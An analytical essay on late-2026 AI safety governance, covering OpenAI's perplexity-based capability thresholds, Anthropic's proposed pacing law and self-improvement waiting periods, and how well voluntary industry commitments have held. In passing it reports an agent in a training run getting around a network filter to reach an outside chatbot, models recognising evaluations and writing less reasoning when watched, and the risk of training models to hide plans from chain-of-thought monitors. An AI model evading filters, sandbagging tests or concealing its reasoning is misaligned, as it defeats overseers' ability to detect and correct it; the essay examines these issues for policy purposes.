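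PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* mentions another objection, from Google DeepMind researchers, that a low perplexity score doesn't prove a model is accurate. They are right, since a model can become very good at predicting popular mistakes. But this is a minor problem for a limit on capability, because an inaccurate model can still be dangerous.

### Monitorability as the first test

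OpenAI thinks the criteria for passing the first threshold should focus on monitorability, because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. Today developers rely heavily on chain-of-thought (CoT) monitoring, in which a person or another model reads the reasoning a model writes out while it works. Brockman said this may become less effective as advanced models do more of their computation without writing it down. OpenAI's only example of a milestone that might allow developers to pass the threshold is "a successor to CoT monitors".

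That is a goal for researchers, but a regulator would need a pass-or-fail test. She might give a model thousands of tasks in which it could cheat, use other records to establish when it did, and require the monitor to catch 99% of those cases. But the model might recognise the test and behave well, so the monitor would have nothing to catch. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when people are evaluating them. A developer could also pass the test by training its model to write innocent-looking reasoning, which may teach the model to hide its plans instead of abandoning them.

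Even an honest pass at 99% might not be enough. If a company's agents carried out a million tasks a day and seriously misbehaved in one in 10,000, there would be 100 incidents a day, and the monitor would miss one on average. Most people would accept that if the worst an agent could do was delete a file, but probably not if it could attack a hospital's computers. Monitoring only detects misbehaviour, so the company would also need a way to stop an agent before it did damage.

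### The missing number, enforcer and timetable

OpenAI's essay doesn't give a number for the first threshold. Pachocki forecast a range of 0.68 to 0.7 but never proposed it as the limit. The range still suggests a threshold, because a developer that wanted to avoid unknown abilities would have to stop before reaching it.

The essay has no timetable either, although OpenAI's own forecasts make one urgent. OpenAI already has a model that scores about 0.76, and if the breakthroughs Pachocki describes come in 2027, a standard that the industry agrees on in 2028 may come too late. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no sign in November that any other developer had accepted the proposed limit. Microsoft published a score but didn't promise to stop at 1.

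The most serious gap is the lack of an enforcer. OpenAI wants progress past a threshold to "require" a demonstration of safeguards, but it doesn't say who would receive the demonstration or who could reject it. In 2023 its leaders at least proposed an international authority with the power to inspect. The 2026 essay concedes that interpreting the standards will take "some degree of judgment". If developers judge their own safeguards, the requirement is a voluntary commitment, but if an agency judges them and can reject them, it is very close to the approval system that OpenAI's September document avoided.

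### OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI argues for shared standards mainly from its own experience. It says it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable rules, and that its September pause for safety and security work came "at a real competitive cost". It says it paused after an agent in a training run got around a network filter and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI had already paused some reinforcement learning after the Hugging Face attack, and Brockman said it had halted 25% of its production engineering projects during a security sprint.

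The pause plausibly put OpenAI at a disadvantage, but the company hasn't said how large it was. Its new flagship model, Astra 6.2, was in use by 17 November, when Willison (2026) wrote that it scored slightly lower than Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on various benchmarks. The pause may have contributed to the lower scores, but there are many other possible reasons for them.

The pause is good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes give up an advantage for safety. Whoever is ahead would reach a common limit first and have to wait, so everyone else could catch up. If OpenAI is as far ahead in pretraining as it seems to believe, it would give up part of its lead under such a limit, which makes the proposal harder to dismiss as self-interest.

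## What law does Anthropic's chief executive propose, and is slowing down enough?

On 30 November, Dario Amodei proposed a law that would let government stop a developer from training a model, using it internally or releasing it. This is much closer to a binding rule than OpenAI's proposal of the same day, which called for capability thresholds without naming an enforcer. But Amodei gave no values for his thresholds, and one estimate suggests that his speed limit on self-improvement would delay superintelligence by only about four months, rather than the year or two he had hoped to gain.

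### From testing to slowing down

In June, Amodei explained that Anthropic had previously supported transparency laws because nobody knew enough about the risks to write more precise rules. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model then showed how much damage AI could do to cybersecurity. Amodei now wanted outsiders to test models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could hasten the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block a model only because of these dangers, and rules would protect developers from political favouritism. He said the most powerful systems might soon resemble nuclear material more than aeroplanes, and would then need stricter measures.

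Anthropic published a legislative framework with the essay. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework would cover a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 FLOP (individual calculations) and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. The developer would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days. The financial thresholds would exempt small companies, even one that found a cheap way to train a dangerous model. Anthropic expects the computing power needed for such models to fall, so it wants government to review the criteria every year and eventually base them on capability.

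The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic also wrote in June that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked for much the same in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. They asked Washington to back an international project to create technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI research if that becomes necessary.

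The letter doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet, which probably made it easier to sign. Fortune (2026) listed Amodei among the signatories, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Altman said in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, so the letter wasn't purely a protest by staff.

Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, identify three claims behind the letter: that companies are close to automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that the option to slow down would help. They support preparing that option, though they are unsure how serious the danger is. This seems right, provided the preparations are cheap and would do little harm if the forecasts are wrong.

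Less than seven weeks after the letter, Amodei called for the slowdown itself. He proposed three steps, of which Anthropic could take only the first, embedded evaluators, alone. The second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on limits. He expected some forms of coordination to need government support for legal reasons. (Competition law can forbid rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.) The third was coordination with authoritarian governments.

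Even if developers agreed to slow down, each would gain by continuing while the others waited. A law can remove this incentive by making them all wait. Amodei also argues that self-regulation isn't enough because a single company that ignores the rules could endanger the public, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

### The five principles

In June, Amodei mainly wanted government to control the release of models. The November outline also covers training and internal use. Like the June proposal, it would apply only to frontier developers. The table draws on accounts in Diario TI and Mynavi News, and its last column lists what a legislature would still have to settle.

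| Principle | What the law would require | What remains to be settled |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Developers assess a new frontier model when they start training it, when they start using it internally and when they release it. They disclose serious incidents. | Who judges whether an assessment is good enough |
| Testing and auditing | An agency or licensed third party tests models, and the authorities can block training, internal use or release. | What risk is unacceptable, and what happens if tests are inconclusive |
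| Embedded evaluators | Outside assessors get access similar to an employee's. | What a company may withhold from them |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | A much more capable model may not help to improve its successors for 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. | How large an improvement counts |
| Pacing by capability | The authorities can block a model that passes a capability threshold without matching progress in safety. | Every threshold |

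Inconclusive tests are already a practical problem. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, reports that OpenAI's Astra model recognised about half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. OpenAI released the model even though its testers had reported that they could not judge the model's safety.

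Whether Amodei's law would have stopped that release depends on who bears the burden of proof. An aircraft manufacturer must show that a new design meets safety standards before the regulator certifies it, so a design without that evidence can't be certified. But Amodei's June proposal let the government block a model "if it is determined" to present unacceptable risks. Under that wording, a regulator with inconclusive tests might have to let the model through. To follow the aviation example, the law would have to make developers demonstrate safety, as OpenAI's essay also says they should.

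The risk assessments have a similar weakness. thezvi supports them in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but doubts that a legislature could specify a report that an unwilling company couldn't easily game. A developer can fill in every section and still leave out what worries its engineers most. Independent auditors would help if they could delay the training run by rejecting the report.

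For the fifth principle, Amodei prefers capability thresholds to a cap on computing power. A cap is easier to measure, but it would restrict large models even if they were harmless. His thresholds are similar to OpenAI's, except that a qualified agency would set them and the authorities could block a developer that failed to meet them. The agency would therefore have to solve the measurement problems that OpenAI's perplexity proposal ran into.

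### Liability, state law and chip exports

Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with AI regulations. If a developer passed every required test but ignored a warning from its own engineers, and its model then shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital could still sue. This liability matters because the regulator will overlook some dangers. But lawsuits alone are a poor defence against the worst outcomes, since they come after the harm and no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions.

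Amodei also wants federal law to be mainly a minimum standard, with states free to go further in most areas. thezvi agrees with him on both points and would accept pre-emption, where a federal law displaces state laws, only on the narrowest terms. Alongside domestic regulation, Amodei wants export controls on chips and limits on China's remote use of data centres, and he backs three bills on chips. These measures are meant to slow Chinese developers while American ones take more care.

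### How much time a waiting period would buy

Suppose the next model would take 180 days to build with the old model's help and 120 days with the new one's. (These figures are invented.) If the law imposes a wait of W days, the company keeps working with the old model and completes W/180 of the project. It then finishes the rest with the new model. The total time is

$$W + 120\left(1-\frac{W}{180}\right) = 120 + W\left(1-\frac{120}{180}\right)$$

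The delay is therefore a third of the wait. A 90-day wait causes a delay of 30 days, a 60-day wait causes 20, and Anthropic's own 14-day rule causes about 5. The delay is shorter than the wait because the old model is still useful.

The next table keeps the old model at 180 days and varies how much the new one helps.

| Days needed with the new model | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait | Total days with a 90-day wait |
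|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 2 | 15 | 165 |
| 120 | 5 | 30 | 150 |
| 60 | 9 | 60 | 120 |
| 18 | 13 | 81 | 99 |

A 90-day wait makes the project 10% longer if the new model saves only 30 days, but more than five times as long if the new model could do the whole job in 18 days. So the rule slows a developer only a little when AI improves slowly and a lot when a new model would dramatically speed up research, which is a good property for a safety rule. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares it to the control rod that keeps a nuclear reactor from running out of control.

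But the wait causes much less delay if the old model is already very fast. Suppose the old model needs 60 days to build a successor and the new one needs 40. Using the old model then delays the successor by 20 days. A 90-day wait delays it no more than a 60-day wait does, because the old model finishes by day 60. The longer wait would still slow the models after that, because the company would always be working with tools at least 90 days old.

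Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the rule in a detailed model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. They say the delays are this short because, as explained above, researchers keep working with an AI model only slightly behind the newest one. The total can exceed 60 days because the wait applies to each new generation. At 20 days lost per generation, as in the invented example, a 126-day delay would take about six generations.

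These results come from one model of a process nobody has observed, so the exact numbers deserve little confidence. Still, the estimated delay is only about a third of the shortest one Amodei hoped for. If the two results are extended in a straight line, gaining a full year would take a wait of about six months. The comparison doesn't cover Amodei's whole plan, because his law would let an agency extend the wait and his capability thresholds could add further delays. But it suggests that without those additions, 60 to 90 days would be too short to achieve his aim.

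Nobody can measure how much a new model speeds up research until researchers have used it. In November METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. That figure compares AI help with no AI help, whereas the waiting rule would only force a company to use an older AI model, which would slow it down much less.

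A company could also avoid the wait by improving its models in steps too small to count as "much more capable". A legislature could prevent this by requiring each model to be compared with the last one that went through the full wait. The law would also have to cover unfinished models, since a half-trained model may already be more capable than the one it will replace.

The exemption for safety work is harder to police. If engineers use the new model to fix errors in the software that trains models, the next model may become both safer and more capable. Banning this work would slow safety research, but allowing it would let a company do a lot of capability research and call it safety work.

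### What Anthropic has done alone

Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining its next model in November. It put this off until January, a delay of six weeks or more, and will wait longer if security and alignment haven't improved enough by then. It continued smaller research projects, according to Mynavi News. It moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that handle pretraining, reinforcement learning and running its models, and is moving more than 100 others. It has also begun to confine its most sensitive training to computing clusters with tightly restricted access.

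Staff found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in Anthropic's internal systems, The Straits Times reports. The company also put off full internal use of one frontier model and paused general release of new ones. Amodei said no incident had prompted the training delay.

Diario TI notes that he presents all these voluntary measures, including the 14-day wait, as experiments rather than permanent commitments. This is reasonable for an untested rule, but an experiment needs a result that would count as failure, and a company can end one whenever it likes.

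Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, so nobody can check the delay. It concedes, however, that Anthropic had already told investors, in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, that it was delaying a training run by more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real.

How much business Anthropic lost by delaying training is harder to tell. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. Any commercial loss would come later, when the next model reached customers weeks after it otherwise would have. Anthropic's example hadn't slowed every competitor, since Google released four Gemini 4 models between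 mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

### Those who think slowing down isn't enough

Some AI safety researchers welcome Amodei's direction but think his proposal falls far short. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, called the proposed waiting periods "too fast" and said the plan wouldn't prevent a dramatic acceleration. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that a regulator can judge models one at a time, because nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model may become. They fear that developers would continue much as before, but with official approval. Both criticisms appear in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

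Eli Lifland, also of the AI Futures Project, would go much further. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international agreement. If China refused, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China.

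The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has also called for a pause on improvements to the algorithms behind frontier models. Thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* reports that he thinks there is a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. Christiano worries that if a company built such a system and held it back, someone could steal it. This is a good reason to strengthen security early, as Anthropic says it is doing, and to slow down before such a system exists.

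Amodei rejects a pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because the benefits of AI are great, and because he believes developers can build it safely. thezvi complains that he hardly defends the claim about safety, and asks whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every country. Amodei's answer would show how much of the disagreement is about China. If he would reject even that pause, his case depends mostly on his confidence in alignment, which Lifland doubts.

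Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to Common Dreams, it would permanently outlaw any AI with greater intellectual abilities than people have, and halt work on advanced AI until the federal government had comprehensive rules for it. Sanders compared the situation to racing towards a cliff, where a driver should brake instead of just easing off the accelerator.

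The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter that the nonprofit Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, is less absolute. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, which it describes as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and controllably. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, signed it.

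Like Amodei's law, the statement would let development continue once certain conditions were met. But it would bar everyone from building superintelligence until scientists and the public agree, whereas Amodei's law would let developers continue until an agency stops them. This difference matters most when experts disagree, as they do now.

### Is a ban easier to enforce than a speed limit?

Much depends on what a ban forbids. A ban on AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities could be read in two ways. If beating people at one task is enough, the law would already forbid chess programs. If the AI must be better at everything, a developer could stay within the law by leaving it bad at writing jokes. "Essentially all cognitive tasks" is a better test, but it is still too vague for a statute, as are the developers' own definitions.

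Like tests for other dangerous abilities, a test for superintelligence would come too late, so a ban would have to forbid an earlier step, such as large training runs. The temporary pause in the Sanders–Casar bill could work this way.

| Rule | What an inspector would have to establish | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause on large training runs | Whether a data centre is training a model above a set size | Better algorithms let developers do more with less computing power |
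| Permanent ban on superintelligence | Whether a model, or its planned successor, would surpass people | The best evidence comes too late |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | What staff and AI agents used the new model for | Safety and capability research can look alike |

A pause on large training runs would be the easiest of these rules to check, because such a run occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The waiting period would be harder to check. A company subject to it could legally run the same chips, so an inspector would need to read the company's internal records to find out how it was using them. Christiano's pause on better algorithms would be much harder to check than either, because a few researchers can test some ideas on a small number of chips.

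But a pause would be harder to sustain than a 90-day wait. A company that obeys the wait loses perhaps a month per model, while one that obeys a pause gives up the product its investors are paying for, so it would have far more reason to lobby, move abroad or cheat. It may also be too late to correct a violation once a company has secretly built a superintelligence, whereas a regulator can fine a company that uses a new model ten days early and extend its next wait.

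So a temporary pause on large training runs is probably easier to enforce than the speed limit for the first few years, but a permanent ban is harder. Congress could also combine the two rules by capping the size of training runs and requiring a wait for any new model below the cap.

### Who would write and apply the rules?

Many critics suspect that Anthropic would benefit from the law it wants. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video startup, argues that when rules are aimed at companies with large legal teams, incumbents get to write them and shut everyone else out. He also complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI without discussing how to align the officials who could block it (Freedom Bunker).

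The worry about startups seems exaggerated, since Amodei would exempt companies outside the frontier. A startup that raised billions to compete with Anthropic would face the same rules, but it could afford to comply. The complaint about officials is more serious because, although Amodei asks for a defined procedure and protection against favouritism, a hostile administration could still block models from a company it disliked. The law could reduce this danger by requiring officials to publish their reasons and allowing a quick appeal to a court.

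Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) claims that the proposed auditors would come from organisations that Anthropic, its investors and its founders control. The article is fiercely partisan and gives little evidence of that control. But AI safety is a small field in which people often know each other and share funders, so conflicts of interest are likely. A law could bar evaluators from taking money from the companies they assess, except for a fee set by the government. It could also have an agency do the testing, which Amodei's proposal already allows.

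Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, has stronger evidence because it concerns Anthropic's actions. He likes most of the November essay, but says Anthropic has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October that would have displaced certain state laws and let government block a model only if catastrophic harm were imminent. That bill is close to the opposite of what Amodei now proposes.

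Amodei says he will make the new law one of his top priorities. Bullock predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong legislation, and suggests testing this by having somebody draft the bill the essay describes and asking Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports it (Common Dreams).

### Trump and the case for leaving AI alone

President Trump rejected the September call for a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto. Axios reported that month that he thought the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. But on 29 September he and six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei says recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators.

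The slogan assumes that the winner will control what it builds. If the first country to build superintelligence loses control of it, winning the race may be worse than coming second. A capable president could respond to a danger, but he would first need to learn about it, and he could extend a waiting period only if a law had created one.

*Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) notes that Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027. This improves the prospects of a law, but Trump can veto it until he leaves office in January 2029. Until then, Amodei's law would need either Trump's signature or two-thirds of both chambers, which would take many Republican votes.

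A better argument for leaving AI alone is that delay also leads to deaths. Amodei's own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI could cure most major diseases within a decade, as Amodei believes, slowing it by a year might mean that many people die who would otherwise have lived.

Rodriguez replies that people could keep using today's models, which could already transform science and medicine. This is only a partial answer, because some cures may need better models. But a permanent loss of control could eliminate all of AI's future benefits, not just the year of benefits lost to a year's delay. So a delay can be worthwhile even if catastrophe is unlikely, provided the extra time reduces the risk enough.

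### Would slowing down hand the lead to China?

Amodei thinks American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that the gap is six to seven months, but would be 13 to 14 if Chinese developers couldn't build on American work. They learn from published research and the outputs of American models, and copy methods that have already proved successful. If American developers slow down, Chinese ones will have less to copy and will slow down somewhat too.

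ChinaTalk therefore expects restrictions on computing power or automated research to shrink the United States' lead but not eliminate it. This seems plausible for a short delay. Gould and Bostock estimate a delay of 126 days, which would use up about two-thirds of a six-and-a-half-month lead if Chinese developers didn't slow down, and less if they did.

Amodei's delay, however, would last a year or two. One year would use up most of even the larger estimate, and two years would exceed it unless export controls slowed China much more or China also agreed to slow down.

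## Do companies' own promises bind them?

Since 2023 AI developers have kept many of their voluntary promises, but their record is much worse on promises that would have required large sacrifices. OpenAI reportedly gave its alignment team only a small part of the computing power it had pledged, and Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause before it had to do so. Nobody outside either company could force it to keep its promise. Some developers have also written limits into their corporate charters. These are harder to abandon, but founders, directors and shareholders hold most of the power to enforce them.

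### OpenAI's missing computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and gave it four years to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured. The team lasted ten months. Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and Goldman (2024) noted a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was folding the team into its broader research.

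A few days later, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited people familiar with the team's work who said the team never got the promised resources. According to Quartz, OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Salvaggio puts the team's share at 1 to 2%, on ageing hardware. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent* traces that figure to an 18-month investigation by the New Yorker. Kahn's sources were unnamed and may have had grievances, but OpenAI could have answered them by publishing the share of computing power the team received.

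The wording of the promise would have made a dispute hard to settle anyway. Suppose OpenAI had 100,000 chips in July 2023 (the real number isn't public). The promise could mean 20,000 chips for the team throughout the four years, or it could mean the work that 20,000 chips do in one year, spread over four, which is 5,000 chips at a time. If the company had doubled its chips by the following summer, the team's share would have been 10% of the total on the first reading and 2.5% on the second. Most people who read the announcement probably thought it meant a fifth of all the chips OpenAI had.

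The team had no contract to enforce, so its members could only complain or leave. Leaving puts some pressure on a company, because skilled researchers are scarce and can join a competitor. Leike, for example, soon joined Anthropic. Amodei uses this pressure deliberately. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him as asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. Amodei says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This seems plausible for practices that staff can see and care about. But the pressure would do little to enforce a promise that most employees would be happy to see broken, such as one that delayed a product and reduced the value of their shares.

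### What companies promised governments in 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to test models before release, protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and report publicly on what their models can and can't do. Nine more companies signed over the following year.

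*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), the most careful check on whether they did, graded all 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average was a little over half. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest developers, each scored at least 60%.

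The weakest area was the security of model weights, where 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The study graded disclosure, so a zero does not necessarily mean that a company's security was poor, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences. But outsiders could not tell which companies were protecting their models and which had done nothing. The study calls this a design flaw, because the White House collected the promises without creating any way to monitor them. Much of their wording was also so vague that it was unclear what a company had to do to comply.

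OpenAI could rank first despite failing to deliver the computing power, because that promise wasn't among the eight commitments. Publishing a report on a new model takes a developer a few weeks of staff time, while setting aside a fifth of its chips leaves it with fewer to train its next product.

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 went further. Sixteen companies, later joined by others, promised governments that they would each publish a safety framework before a summit in Paris the following February. The signatories, which included most of the leading developers, would each name the level of risk they considered intolerable. In the extreme, they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep the risk below that level.

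Each company chose its own threshold, however, and judged for itself whether a model had crossed it. Several signatories had published no framework by the deadline. Musk's xAI published a draft in February 2025, said a revised version would follow within three months, and released it in August. The commitments set no penalty for any of this. They did have some effect. Several companies that had no framework before Seoul now have one, and critics and legislators can try to hold a company to what it has published.

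### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was the most demanding framework of this kind. It set levels of model ability and the safeguards required at each. If the company's models improved faster than its safeguards, the policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted by PC Gamer. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund describe the version that took effect on 24 February 2026 as the most significant update so far. That version no longer contains an unconditional commitment to pause.

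Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. The first was that the levels had proved ambiguous. For example, its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

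The second reason was political. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a level would persuade governments to act, but they acted slowly, and American policy moved towards competitiveness and growth. The third was that one company may be unable to provide the safeguards required at the highest levels. Anthropic cites RAND, a research institute, which reported that security good enough to stop the most capable states is "currently not possible".

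The first reason is a weak argument for removing the pledge. Anthropic says that when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a level, it applied the stricter safeguards anyway, which seems a good way to handle ambiguity. The third reason describes the situation the company made the pledge for. A developer that promised to pause until the necessary safeguards exist should do so.

Anthropic's better argument is in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which describes a "collective action problem": if Anthropic paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. This could well be true, but Anthropic also had competitors when it made the pledge in 2023, so it could have made the same argument then. It changed the pledge when stopping had become far more expensive, and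 it judged for itself whether a pause would help the world, even though it benefits from continuing.

Anthropic says its old policy pushed it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It switched these filters on in May 2025, and says it could do this alone at reasonable cost. It also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version.

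The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's own plans are mostly "nonbinding but publicly-declared" goals, and it will publicly grade its own progress on them. The company must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. The chief executive and another senior official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, decide whether the risks are acceptable. An outside reviewer has to examine the report only if it both covers models that can dramatically speed up research and leaves out important information.

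Some of the internal rules make it easier to detect a broken promise. Staff can report breaches anonymously, everyone with regular clearance can read the full risk reports, and no contract may stop a former employee from raising safety concerns in public. But these rules don't attach any consequence to breaking a promise. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* concludes that the company has basically given up on hard commitments and will rely on arguments that it finds reasonable.

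Nine months later Anthropic delayed a training run although no pledge required it to. So a company may stop without having promised to, and it may also fail to stop after promising to. Competitors and governments can plan around a firm pledge, but they couldn't have planned around this delay because Anthropic announced it the same week the run was due. They also can't rely on a pledge that the company may withdraw.

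### The voluntary arrangements of 2026

In an executive order signed on 2 June 2026, President Trump asked frontier developers to show the government their models before release. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to allow for up to 30 days of government access and to prepare for a classified testing process. Latham & Watkins (2026) noted that federal agencies had until 1 August to work out the details.

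An earlier draft was stricter. *Free to Build* (2026) reports that it allowed the government 90 days, and that Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had lobbied against it. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Trump was due to sign the draft on 21 May but rejected it hours before, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns.

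The order does not penalise a developer that refuses. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* stresses that participation is voluntary, and *Free to Build* stresses that companies keep full control of what they build and when they release it. In practice, a large company may find it hard to refuse the government, which is also a customer and writes the rules on chips and data centres. Washington's delay of GPT-5.6 suggests that informal pressure can work. But such pressure depends on who is in office and how the company gets on with them.

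The framework was also secret. On 9 September a coalition ranging from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right asked Trump to publish it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepted that some parts might need to stay confidential, but said the public should know the standards and how the process works. It added that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could help entrench them. Companies keep voluntary commitments mainly to avoid embarrassment, but if a developer ignored a secret framework, the public would probably never find out.

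On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a public, one-page document. Each company promised four layers of control. It will monitor its models during training and use, especially for dangerous abilities and unauthorised access to computers. An internal team will check the monitoring, and an outside auditor or evaluator will check it again. An independent board committee will receive their reports and make sure the problems get fixed.

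The auditor assesses only whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", according to the accord's text as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), and the company decides what is intended. If a developer plans to review one in every hundred sessions in which its agents use the internet, the auditor could confirm that it does this and give it a clean report, even if one in a hundred is far too few. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord names no common auditor or testing method.

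Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) says that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding". Zuckerberg replied to sceptics, in effect, that the leaders of every major American laboratory had still taken a significant step by committing to several layers of audits. He has a point, since Meta and xAI had previously promised much less.

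The accord became more precise on 3 December, when officials met the companies to agree dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. By the January date it "will aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance. A company that has no auditor on 1 January will clearly have broken its commitment, but the accord gives nobody the authority to act. The text says it may make sense to turn these steps into law as the technology develops. The administration's new Super Intelligence Force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities about 120 days after Trump announced it on 4 October, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains.

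### What companies say and what they lobby for

A company that wants binding rules can help get them passed. OpenAI's record on this is mixed at best. According to Salvaggio, Altman recommended risk-management measures to Congress, but OpenAI later lobbied for a veto of California's SB 1047, which contained similar ones. Salvaggio adds that the company pressed the European Union to weaken parts of its AI Act.

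Much of the political money linked to OpenAI comes from its leaders personally. Goldman reports that Greg Brockman, the company's president, is the biggest donor to Leading the Future, a political action committee that supports industry-friendly AI policies and started in 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, is considered a force behind it. The committee campaigned against Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who wrote New York's RAISE Act, though OpenAI endorsed the law in June 2026. A legislator in another state might reasonably conclude that OpenAI's president will help pay to defeat anyone who writes a safety law, even if the company praises the law after it passes.

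Brockman is entitled to spend his own money, and the committee doesn't speak for OpenAI. But he signed OpenAI's essay of 30 November, which asks all developers to accept capability limits. If he wants those limits to become law, he is helping to fund a campaign that works against that goal, or at least makes legislators more nervous about proposing the limits.

Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigned for state safety laws, thought the April paper was a real improvement on OpenAI's earlier documents and liked its ideas on auditing and incident reports. He hoped it would end attacks on politicians who support the same policies. Calvin has also accused OpenAI of using its lawsuit with Musk as a pretext to intimidate critics, including Encode, while California was debating SB 53, a later safety law. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied in October 2025 that Encode had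 intervened in the lawsuit on Musk's side and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding Encode.

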